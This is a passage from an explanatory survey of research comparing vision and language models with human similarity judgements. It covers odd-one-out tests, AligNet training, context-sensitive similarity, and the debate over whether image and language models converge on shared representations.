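Rosenberg and colleagues also replaced the photographs with written descriptions of each scene's layout, for example that a church's altar was about 25 metres in front of the viewer. People answered the questions about walking and sitting fairly well from the text, with a distance of 0.11. The models' distance was 0.22, worse than their 0.16 with the photographs, so poor vision does not seem to be the main cause of the gap between models and people. One possible cause is that people rarely mention in captions where someone could sit, because it is obvious from experience. However, the score measures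 how closely answers resemble people's, not whether they are correct, so a model would be penalized for naming a sensible seat that no person mentioned.

### Whether people take shortcuts too

People also rely on cues that can mislead them. In the 2026 tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, people followed the written word instead of the object 32.5% of the time. Shape is not always the correct cue either. "Cat" is not inherently the right answer for a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and people's preference for shape could just as well be called a bias. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, participants still chose the shape much of the time.

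This reply counts against the idea that people see what things really are while models only exploit correlations, but it does less to show that models share human concepts. Two systems can both take shortcuts and still make mistakes on different pictures, and where their mistakes differ, a person can't predict the model's from their own. What people attend to also depends on their purpose. Robbins points out that a coffee mug belongs with other drinkware in a cupboard but goes wherever it fits in a packing box. That flexibility belongs to the context part of the gap, and a test with one fixed question can't measure it.

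### From altered pictures to ordinary ones

In ordinary photographs the cues nearly always agree, because a cat's outline usually comes with cat fur. Two networks that rely on opposite cues when the cues conflict could therefore agree on the label for every photograph in a normal collection. The altered pictures are unlike anything in most training sets, so a strange answer may reflect unfamiliarity as well as a preference for one cue.

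The importance of a cue also varies with what the images show. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network on satellite images, smoothing the texture harmed performance much more than it did for everyday photographs. Removing colour was especially damaging on most of their medical image collections. Fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns, so relying on texture rather than shape makes sense for satellite images.

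Unusual but unaltered photographs avoid some of these problems. Robbins's example is a Sphynx cat, which is naturally hairless. A person recognises it as a cat, but Robbins expects that many AI systems would call it an elephant. A system that relied on shape might mistake it for a tiger, an error that a person can understand.

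## Comparisons with human similarity judgements

In the tests on altered pictures, people and networks mostly had to name what was shown, which reveals little about which pictures they treat as similar. To compare their similarity judgements, researchers ask people which pictures are most alike, calculate which are most alike from a model's features, and measure how often the answers agree.

### The first comparisons

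The designers of the 1990s retrieval systems assumed that people would see pictures with similar colours and textures as similar. Squire and Pun tested this assumption in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Assessments of Image Similarity* (1997) and published a fuller version as *Assessing Agreement Between Human and Machine Clusterings of Image Databases* (1998). People sorted a set of images into groups, several programs sorted the same images by their features, and Squire and Pun measured how well the groupings agreed.

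The groups had no names, so nobody could simply count matching labels. One solution is to go through every pair of images and check whether both groupings keep the pair together or both separate it. However, two groupings will agree on most pairs by luck. Suppose a person and a program each sort 100 images into ten groups of ten at random. Each has only a 9% chance of putting a given pair together, so they agree on about 83.5% of pairs without having anything in common. A corrected score counts this as 0 and perfect agreement as 1:

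corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

An impressive-looking 90% then becomes 0.065/0.165, or 0.39. Squire and Pun considered a correction for chance vital.

Squire (1998), in *Using human partitionings of image sets to learn a similarity-based distance measure*, measured the similarity of two images by how often people had put them in the same group. When a program grouped images using this measure, its groups matched people's groups better than those from any feature-based method in the study. This is unsurprising because the measure was built from people's own choices, but it also shows that people largely agreed with one another. Squire also trained a small network to predict the measure from image features, so that it could cover images nobody had sorted. Many recent studies take the same approach.

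Rogowitz, Frese and colleagues (1998), in *Perceptual image similarity experiments*, chose 97 photographs with a wide range of subjects, viewing distances and colours. They measured the similarity of every pair in four ways, two using experiments with people and two using algorithms, and turned each set of measurements into a map on which similar pictures lie close together. The maps based on people's judgements had two main dimensions, one running from pictures of people to pictures without them, and the other from natural to artificial scenes. An algorithm based on colour produced a roughly similar map, although neither dimension is itself a colour or a texture. This is plausible because forests and beaches tend to have different colours from offices. A colour measure can match a human distinction when the two are correlated, as with the orange disc and sunsets.

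Neural networks later predicted human similarity judgements better than lists of visual features did, but at first they did not outperform lists of categories. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, 16 people judged the similarity of 92 isolated objects on a grey background. Their judgements formed four main clusters, including one for humans. Simple category descriptions of the objects predicted these judgements better than the networks did.

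### Picking the odd one out

When people rate similarity from 0 to 10, one person's 6 may be another person's 8. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem by showing three pictures and asking which fits least with the others. Choosing one picture also identifies the other two as the most similar pair.

The largest collection of such answers uses THINGS, a set of photographs of everyday objects. It has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, each shown in a single photograph. These answers cover less than 0.5% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three.

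A model can do the odd-one-out task without understanding the question. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) compute an embedding for each of the three pictures and the dot product of each pair of embeddings. The two pictures with the highest dot product count as the most similar, and the third is the model's odd one out.

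*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture. The numbers below are invented. The probabilities are calculated from the similarities as in the contrastive loss, with a temperature of 1.

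| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | Starfish | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Fox and starfish | Cat | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| Cat and starfish | Fox | 0.4 | 0.17 |

This model's answer is the cat, but the probabilities also show how close it came to the usual human answer.

Random guessing matches the human choice a third of the time, and no model should be expected to reach 100%, because people disagree. If 60% of people pick the starfish, 30% the cat and 10% the fox, a model that always answers "starfish" will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and no other fixed answer can do better. The noise ceiling estimates this limit for a whole test. For THINGS it is 66.67%, so a model that scores 50% is halfway between guessing and the limit.

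### Sixty-six properties

Researchers can also use the answers to infer which properties would explain people's choices. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes how Du and colleagues (2025) did this for people and two AI models. Du's team took 4.7 million human choices about the THINGS objects and generated matching sets with ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts pictures. From each set, they derived 66 numbers for every object.

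The method starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until they predict the choices. It doesn't allow negative numbers and pushes most of them towards zero. Each number therefore tends to stand for one property that an object has to some degree, and two objects become more similar only through properties they share. Suppose there were two properties, "animal" and "fine pattern", and a zebra scored (1.5, 1.0), a cow (1.5, 0) and a tartan blanket (0, 1.2). The zebra and the cow have a similarity of 2.25, the zebra and the blanket 1.2, and the cow and the blanket 0, so the blanket is the odd one out. If the blanket scored 2.5 for pattern, the cow would be the odd one out.

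Many of the properties that Du and colleagues derived from the models' choices were easy to name, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The models' numbers also corresponded closely to the human ones, and to activity in brain areas that respond especially to faces and to places. ChatGPT-3.5 had no pictures, so it must have acquired much of this structure from text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language models, whose internal representations of concepts predicted human judgements.

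Some of the resemblance comes from the method, which describes any set of choices in terms of a few dozen positive properties. The method doesn't determine which properties they are, so the match in content is evidence that the two similarity structures are alike. But the numbers summarise choices, and a model could make the same choices without representing those 66 properties anywhere. Many sets of three THINGS objects are also easy, such as two animals and a tool, and these can raise agreement without testing finer distinctions.

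### Networks, monkeys and people

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison beyond objects. It reports results on the same three tasks for more than 200 trained networks, macaque monkeys, American adults and children, and adults from the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. Each task was to choose the picture that matched a sample picture. The match depended on similar appearance and meaning in one task, on how regular a shape was in another, and on relations between things in the most abstract task.

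As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices both differed more from those of human adults. Li and colleagues suggest that such networks may resemble an earlier stage of human development or evolution rather than a completely different kind of mind. Their other analysis offers some support, as it compared the whole pattern of similarities inside each network with the pattern for each group of people and found shared structure with all the groups.

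The resemblance between monkeys and networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they could do badly on relational tasks for unrelated reasons, and could depart from adult choices by a similar amount while making different mistakes. Including Tsimane adults and children is useful, though, since most similarity judgements come from adults in online studies. A finding that holds for all of these groups is less likely to reflect one culture's schooling.

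Larger networks sometimes did better on shapes and relations. But *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), a page describing the same research, reports that size could reduce agreement with how people group things by meaning. Muttenthaler and colleagues found an example of this.

### Broad categories and fine ones

Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Nature*, November 2025) suspected that vision models capture small differences between similar things better than broad groupings. Dogs and fish look very different, but people know that both are animals. Training a network on ImageNet does little to make it represent this, because the training penalizes mistaking a dog for a truck no more than mistaking a dog for a fish.

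Their test, called Levels, had three kinds of triplet, all made from ImageNet photographs:

- Broad triplets showed three things from different categories.
- Fine triplets showed three things from the same category.
- Boundary triplets showed two things from one category and one from another.

ImageNet contains many dog breeds and bird species, so the researchers merged its classes into 717 larger groups and sampled evenly from those. The final data came from 473 people, and five people saw each triplet. Under the instructions, people could base their choices on either meaning or appearance. They typically took 2.0 seconds on boundary triplets, 3.1 on fine ones and 3.3 on broad ones.

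Muttenthaler and colleagues measured human agreement by comparing each person's choice with the most common choice among the others who saw the same triplet. The two matched 61.9% of the time on broad triplets, 65.9% on fine ones and 89.2% on boundary ones. The researchers scored each model by how often it matched the most common human answer.

Before any further training, the models scored between 35% and 57% on the broad triplets. ViT-L, a large network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into classes, scored lowest, barely better than guessing. A smaller version of the same network scored 40.1%. On the boundary triplets, however, ViT-L scored 93.7%, the best of all the models at this stage. This is the situation described earlier, in which a model labels things correctly but relates them to one another in unfamiliar ways. A medium-sized version, for example, placed lizards close to some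 plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

Models that can answer questions did better. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, the three images in sequence and asked which was least like the others. It scored 61.3% on both broad and fine triplets and 89.9% on boundary triplets, with no special training on similarity judgements. An earlier and smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 55.0% on the broad triplets. Much stronger models have appeared since, so a general-purpose model could probably score higher now.

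### Teaching a model to judge as people do

The human answers in THINGS cover fewer than 2,000 photographs. Lampinen and Greff explain that a powerful vision model trained directly on these answers soon overfits to them and forgets much of what it could do before. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the answers to build a model that imitates people, then used that model to generate a much larger training set.

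They began with a version of SigLIP and left its network unchanged. They only added a final step that turns each embedding x into a new one:

x′ = Wx + b

Here W is a grid of learned weights and b is a list of learned numbers. This transformation can stretch, rotate and mix the entries of an embedding but can't extract anything new from the picture. Training adjusted W and b so that the new similarities predicted people's choices. A penalty kept W close to a uniform scaling, which would preserve the relations between pictures. The adjusted model, called the teacher, agreed with people on 61.7% of THINGS triplets, up from 44.2%.

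Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the teacher on probabilities instead of single answers. They first fitted a statistical model to the THINGS choices and used it to estimate how likely people were to choose each of the three pictures. If the estimates for the fox, the starfish and the cat were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the teacher would learn to give the starfish a probability of about 0.7 rather than 1.

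They then used the teacher to process the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs and grouped the photographs by similarity. They made each new triplet from two pictures in one group and one in another. The resulting training set, called AligNet, has ten million triplets, and the teacher rather than people supplied the answer probabilities for each.

Finally, they trained several other models, called students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For each triplet the penalty adds up, over the three possible answers,

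p × ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the starfish 0.7, the cat 0.2 and the fox 0.1, and the student starts with the probabilities in the earlier table. The penalty is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.31) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.52) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.17), or about 0.32. If training moves the student to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the penalty falls to 0.02. A second penalty grows as the student's weights move away from their original values, which helps it keep its existing skills.

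The table shows the percentage of Levels triplets on which each model matched the most common human answer, before and after this training.

| Model | What it first learned from | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet classes | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa | Captioned pictures | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| SigLIP, smaller version | Captioned pictures | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
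| DINOv1 | Pictures without captions | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures without captions | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |

The broad scores rose most, to between 66% and 69%. ViT-L went from last place to first. The students also became much more like one another, but this isn't independent evidence that they learned the right structure, since they all copied the same teacher.

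Embeddings changed according to the kind of thing each picture showed. Two pictures of dogs moved closer together, an owl and a truck moved further apart, and lizards moved away from fruit and towards other animals. The student models had no list of which things count as animals or vehicles. However, the sampling of triplets already favoured broad groups, because two of the three pictures always came from the same group.

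### Where the improvement came from

Students might have improved by copying SigLIP, a strong model, with no help from the human judgements. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained some students on a teacher trained without the THINGS answers. They also applied only the final step, Wx + b, to each student's own embeddings, without changing its network. The table gives scores on the broad triplets.

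| Model | Original | Copying a teacher without human judgements | Final step only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35.5 | 57.8 | 41.8 | 68.6 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |

Human judgements clearly mattered, because every model did worse without them, and DINOv2 became worse than it had been originally.

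The "final step only" column is the most relevant to the feature part of the gap. For CapPa and SigLIP, which learned from captions, changing only the final step worked as well as the full method. Their embeddings already contained the information needed to tell animals from vehicles, but other properties counted for more in the similarity calculation. ViT-L's embeddings seem to have lost much of that information, or stored it in a form that this simple step couldn't use, so its whole network had to change.

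Agreement also rose on similarity judgements from earlier psychological studies. In one, people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar objects were close together. Muttenthaler and colleagues ranked all the pairs of pictures by similarity, once for people and once for each model, and scored how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The score for a medium-sized relative of ViT-L rose from 0.06 to 0.75. In a separate test, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that nine AligNet models matched people's odd-one-out choices 57.9% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the original models. The AligNet models were also somewhat better at predicting activity in a brain area involved in recognising objects.

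### Hesitation, new categories and unusual photographs

People take longer over triplets that they find difficult, whereas a model's uncertainty appears in whether the probabilities it gives the three answers are nearly equal or very unequal. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured this with entropy, the sum of −p × ln p over the three answers. Entropy is 1.10 if each probability is a third and 0.39 if the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

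Before AligNet training, the models' uncertainty, measured by entropy, had almost no relation to people's response times on the broad triplets. After training, the correlation was about 0.5 in the paper's main text and about 0.4 in its supplement. Both figures are higher than the 0.33 correlation between response times and disagreement among participants, though five answers per triplet measure disagreement only roughly. A model trained to match people's probabilities will probably be unsure about many of the same triplets as they are, so some correlation is expected, even though the training data contained no response times.

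AligNet training also improved student models on tasks other than similarity judgements. In one-shot classification, a model gets one labelled example of each class and must then sort new pictures. AligNet training helped in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and picture collection, and DINOv2's score on a collection of pet pictures rose to 2.7 times its original value. One picture of a lizard labelled "animal" helps a model classify horses if the model places lizards near other animals, but misleads it if the model places them near fruit.

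The models also performed better when the examples of a category changed between training and testing. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models often misclassify and people usually get right. These gains suggest that AligNet did more than teach the students to pass odd-one-out tests. A cue that happened to match human judgements on ordinary triplets would be unlikely to help with photographs chosen because the usual cues fail.

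### Scoring above human agreement

On the broad triplets, an individual's choice matched the majority choice of the other people 61.9% of the time, while all the AligNet models scored above 65%. The scoring method alone can produce this result, so it does not necessarily mean that the models' judgements are more human than people's.

Suppose that on every triplet each person has a 60% chance of choosing the most popular answer and a 20% chance of choosing each of the other two. Five people answer, and ties are broken at random. Each person matches the most common choice of the other four only about 49% of the time, because both the person and the group sometimes choose something else. A model that always gives the most popular answer matches the most common choice of all five about 77% of the time. The model scores higher because it never gives an unusual answer, even though it understands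 the pictures no better than the people do.

The 61.9% measures how well a typical individual predicts the group, and it doesn't limit what a model could score. The 66.67% for THINGS is closer to a true ceiling, because researchers mostly compare models with individual answers on that test. The AligNet models scored between 59% and 63% on THINGS, below that ceiling. Together, the two results suggest that the models had learned what people typically choose but still missed something in that pattern.

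### Limits of a borrowed judgement

Human answers about 1,854 photographs determined how the teacher model judged more than a million others. If the teacher misjudged something that THINGS barely covers, the student models learned its mistake. This seems to have happened to some extent. On an older set of ratings within single categories, AligNet training improved agreement for animals and cars but made no apparent difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest this is because THINGS contains more objects related to animals and cars. The photographs also show objects, so nothing in the training covers a student demonstration or a mood.

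Levels uses photographs from ImageNet, as did the AligNet training, so it is an easier test than one using pictures from elsewhere. But gains were also large on the earlier psychological studies, which used other pictures.

The models also learned to imitate an average person. Lampinen and Greff give lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle as a triplet on which people disagree. One person might put the lemons with the gazelle because both come from nature, while another puts them with the telephone booth because both are brightly coloured. If half of all people consistently reason one way and half the other, the teacher learns probabilities of 50% each, just as it would if every person were undecided. In the first case the average describes nobody, and a system that relies on it can't distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within one person. Muttenthaler and colleagues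 acknowledge that judgements may vary between individuals and cultures. Their participants were 18 to 50 years old and fluent in English.

Agreement on triplets doesn't establish that people and models choose for the same reasons. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people pick the cake as the odd one out, but a model could do so because the animals are outdoors, because the cake has candles or because it is the only thing that isn't an animal. Although one choice gives very little information, millions together rule out many explanations, and the better scores on difficult photographs rule out more. Explanations that fit every choice tested would still remain. A separate question is whether this training also makes a model's internal workings easier to interpret.

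### Similarity changes with context

In all of these models, each picture has one fixed embedding, so two pictures always have the same similarity. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements change with context. In his best-known example, people chose the country most similar to Austria. Sweden was the most popular answer when the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, but Hungary was the most popular when Norway replaced Poland. Poland and Hungary, both communist, formed a natural pair that left Austria with Sweden, whereas Sweden and Norway formed a Scandinavian pair that left Austria with Hungary.

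Tversky also pointed out that people are more likely to remark that a portrait resembles a person than that the person resembles the portrait. No measure based on distance can capture this, since the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. He proposed comparing lists of properties instead:

similarity of a to b = θ × (what they share) − α × (what only a has) − β × (what only b has)

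If α is larger than β, the similarity score can depend on which thing is compared to which. Suppose a portrait and its sitter share three properties, the portrait has one that the sitter lacks, and the sitter has four that the portrait lacks. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the portrait's similarity to the sitter is 3 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.4, and the sitter's similarity to the portrait is 3 − 3.2 − 0.2 = −0.4.

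Distances can still model human similarity judgements well if the context decides how much each property counts, as the psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to neural networks in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. They used data in which people saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned each answer into six triplets, each with the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones. The model had to identify the rejected picture, with the query as context.

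Their program takes the embedding of the context picture and produces a grid of weights, A, that changes how the other pictures are compared:

similarity of i and j in context c = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

In the simplest case, A multiplies each entry by a weight before the products are added up. One of their examples uses a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Suppose an embedding had only two entries, for "animal" and "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8).

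| Context | Weights for animal and vehicle | Dog and cart | Canoe and cart | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Dog |
| A deer | 2 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Canoe |

When the context was a picture of a deer, both people and the program rejected the canoe. Without the context, the program rejected the dog instead. Across six models, using the context improved accuracy by up to 15% over ignoring it. The gain appeared in both the original models and those with AligNet training, so a better fixed similarity structure did not make context unnecessary.

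The size of the gain is hard to interpret because people had compared the pictures with the "context" itself. They had rejected the canoe because it was unlike a deer. A simpler program could have picked whichever of the three pictures was least like the deer, without changing how it compared the three with one another. The experiment is therefore closer to a search by example than to Tversky's question about Austria, where the other options changed the answer.

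The program searches by example, so it bears directly on the context part of the gap. Its weights do what relevance feedback did in the 1990s, but a network trained on many people's choices sets them from a single picture, so the user doesn't have to mark a page of results first. The program still has to infer the user's purpose from that picture. Born and colleagues say future versions should include the influence of goals and recent experiences. Without them, someone who submits a photograph of a red chair to find any chair gets the same weights as someone who wants only red chairs.

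## Comparisons between image models and language models

The models that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained got part of their similarity structure from people, but most models are not trained this way. One network may learn only from pictures and another only from text, and nothing in their training compares them. If they still arrived at the same similarity structure, it would probably come from the world that both pictures and text describe.

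Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different goals, data and types of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model would infer what casts them.

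### Counting shared neighbours

The usual test needs a collection of pictures with captions. The image model embeds the pictures and the language model embeds the captions. For every item, each model produces a list of the k nearest other items. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all the items:

overlap = average of (number of neighbours on both lists) / k

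Here is an invented collection of six items, with k = 2.

| Item | Image model's nearest two | Language model's nearest two | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset over the sea | Beach, orange | Beach, ship | 1/2 |
| Beach at noon | Ship, sunset | Ship, sunset | 2/2 |
| Ship at sea | Beach, sunset | Beach, sunset | 2/2 |
| Orange on dark cloth | Sunset, lemons | Lemons, apple pie | 1/2 |
| Bowl of lemons | Orange, sunset | Orange, apple pie | 1/2 |
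| Apple pie | Lemons, orange | Lemons, orange | 2/2 |

The average is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Random lists would average 0.4, because each item has five possible neighbours and a list holds two of them. The score doesn't depend on exact distances. The beach could be much further from the sunset in the image model without changing the score, as long as the beach stayed among the sunset's two nearest neighbours.

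Huh and colleagues compared image and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, scoring each pair by the average fraction of ten nearest neighbours they shared. The score expected by chance is about 0.01. They found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of image models, and that better image models also matched language models more closely. The scores were low, however. On the same pictures, the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA score 0.135, so they share between one and two neighbours out of ten on average.

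Huh and colleagues explain the trend by the number of tasks that models learn. Each new task rules out some ways of representing the world. Representing only whether there is a flat horizon, for example, is enough to tell sunsets from oranges but not ships from beaches. Fewer options therefore remain for a model that does many things well, and a larger model is more likely to find the best of them. This is a reason to expect the options to narrow, but several quite different ones might remain.

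Other evidence also suggests some shared structure. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that matched pictures to words using only the pattern of similarities within each model, without learning from captioned pictures. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the method labelled 51.1% of pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Removing agreement that arises by chance

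Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width, the number of entries in an embedding. When embeddings have many entries and are compared on only about a thousand pictures, some patterns match by chance. The other is depth, the number of layers. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, while a 24-layer and a 32-layer model give 768.

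Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, then repeat the whole comparison many times. Any agreement that remains is chance. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A score below the threshold counts as 0. If a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.31, their calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.130. Calibration reduces the apparent improvement from 0.10 to 0.005.

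Calibration had a similar effect on measures that compare all the similarities in two models at once. With centered kernel alignment (CKA), the best known of these measures, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. With neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the distances between neighbours. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

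A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the calibration may remove too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a threshold based on the best of many layers rises with the effective number of dimensions in a model's embeddings. Within one family of language models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared a fixed layer, such as the last, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall structure converges.

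### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have only a few other cars as possible neighbours, so two models can agree simply because there are few options. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched a larger collection for their nearest neighbours under DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA.

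| Collection | Overlap of the nearest ten | Overlap of the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million web items | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In the large collection, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both match the query well, but they are different items. The overlap between two image models, or between two language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew, so the collection's size alone does not explain the collapse in agreement between image models and language models. When Koepke and colleagues let each list grow with the collection so that it always held the nearest 1% of items, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

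The original test also assumes that pictures and captions match one to one. When Koepke and colleagues tried collections with 11 generated captions for each photograph, or 12 generated pictures for each description, overlap fell again. With 12 pictures of the same scene, a picture's nearest neighbours are likely to be the other 11, while the description's nearest neighbours are descriptions of other scenes. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that this is a fault in the measure as much as in the models. A version of the measure that merged the duplicates and adjusted the length of the lists remained stable.

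Short captions might also hide agreement by leaving out most of what a picture shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They then compared the models' similarity rankings, as Muttenthaler and colleagues had done for models and people. Agreement between image and language models reached 51–58% of the agreement between image models. Among photographs of a single class, it reached 77–85%. This fits poorly with the claim that the models differ mainly in the details, although the two percentages are relative to different maximums.

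### Captions and newer language models

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that agreement between image models and language models should keep growing as the models improve. Koepke and colleagues checked 55 language models and found that the newer ones no longer followed the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly held on simpler tests of predicting text.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace much of this to the captions. They compared 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the models' agreement with the image model DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.26 on short machine-written ones. On DOCCI, which has careful descriptions written by people, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth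 of their length. The quality of the captions therefore seems to matter more than their length. Scores on an arithmetic test showed no such correlation, which makes sense because arithmetic has little to do with knowing what things look like.

Agreement between image and language models rose above 0.3 on the better captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The image and language models had never been trained together, but they agreed more than CLIP's own image and text networks did. CLIP's contrastive loss compares pictures only with captions, so it doesn't directly reward the two networks for having the same neighbours.

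### Neighbours without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap looks at nearby items and ignores distances, while measures such as CKA look at the whole collection and depend on how similar the items are. The paper separated the two changes by adding a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. This measure counts the links that two models share in their minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the items together.

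Both measures rose with model size across 204 pairs of image and language models, even after calibration. You et al. concluded that the shared structure extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, Shi et al. found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly duplicates the old one.

Their test of distances is more informative. For each neighbour that two models shared, You and colleagues gave credit according to how closely the models agreed on its distance, after putting both models on a common scale:

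credit = exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The middle column of the table shows the credit for a neighbour that is 10% further away in one model than in the other.

| τ | Credit for a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.001 | 5.8% |

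A stricter test must give lower scores, so the drop in scores alone proves little. But the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter. Larger models agree more about which things are close together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how close those things are.

### Directions that change a model's answer

Embeddings are useful only through what a model does with them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied the directions that drive models' outputs. For each word, they calculated which small change to a model's internal numbers would most increase its tendency to produce that word. This gives each model a set of directions, one for "dog", one for "elephant" and so on.

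The researchers looked for a rotation that would align one model's directions with another's. They fitted the rotation on some words and tested it on others. A rotation keeps lengths and angles the same, so a good fit means the two sets of directions have nearly the same shape.

In one test, researchers subtracted the "dog" direction from the "elephant" direction in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained only on text. They used a rotation to map the result into Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, and added it to the numbers representing one half of a picture with a dog in each half. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. Across many such tests with four language models, it named the new object in the altered half 92% of the time.

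Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures and text together, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with 19 networks trained only to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A rotated direction from a language model multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20. In log-odds, this effect was 23% as large as that of the classifier's own direction. In the opposite test, from classifier to language model, the figure was 20%. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so the broad category was largely what carried over.

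DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from pictures without captions or labels, showed no match in these directions. The ImageNet classifiers had never read text either, but people had chosen their 1,000 classes and sorted their training photographs, so part of their agreement with language models could come from those human choices.

### Two streets and two birds

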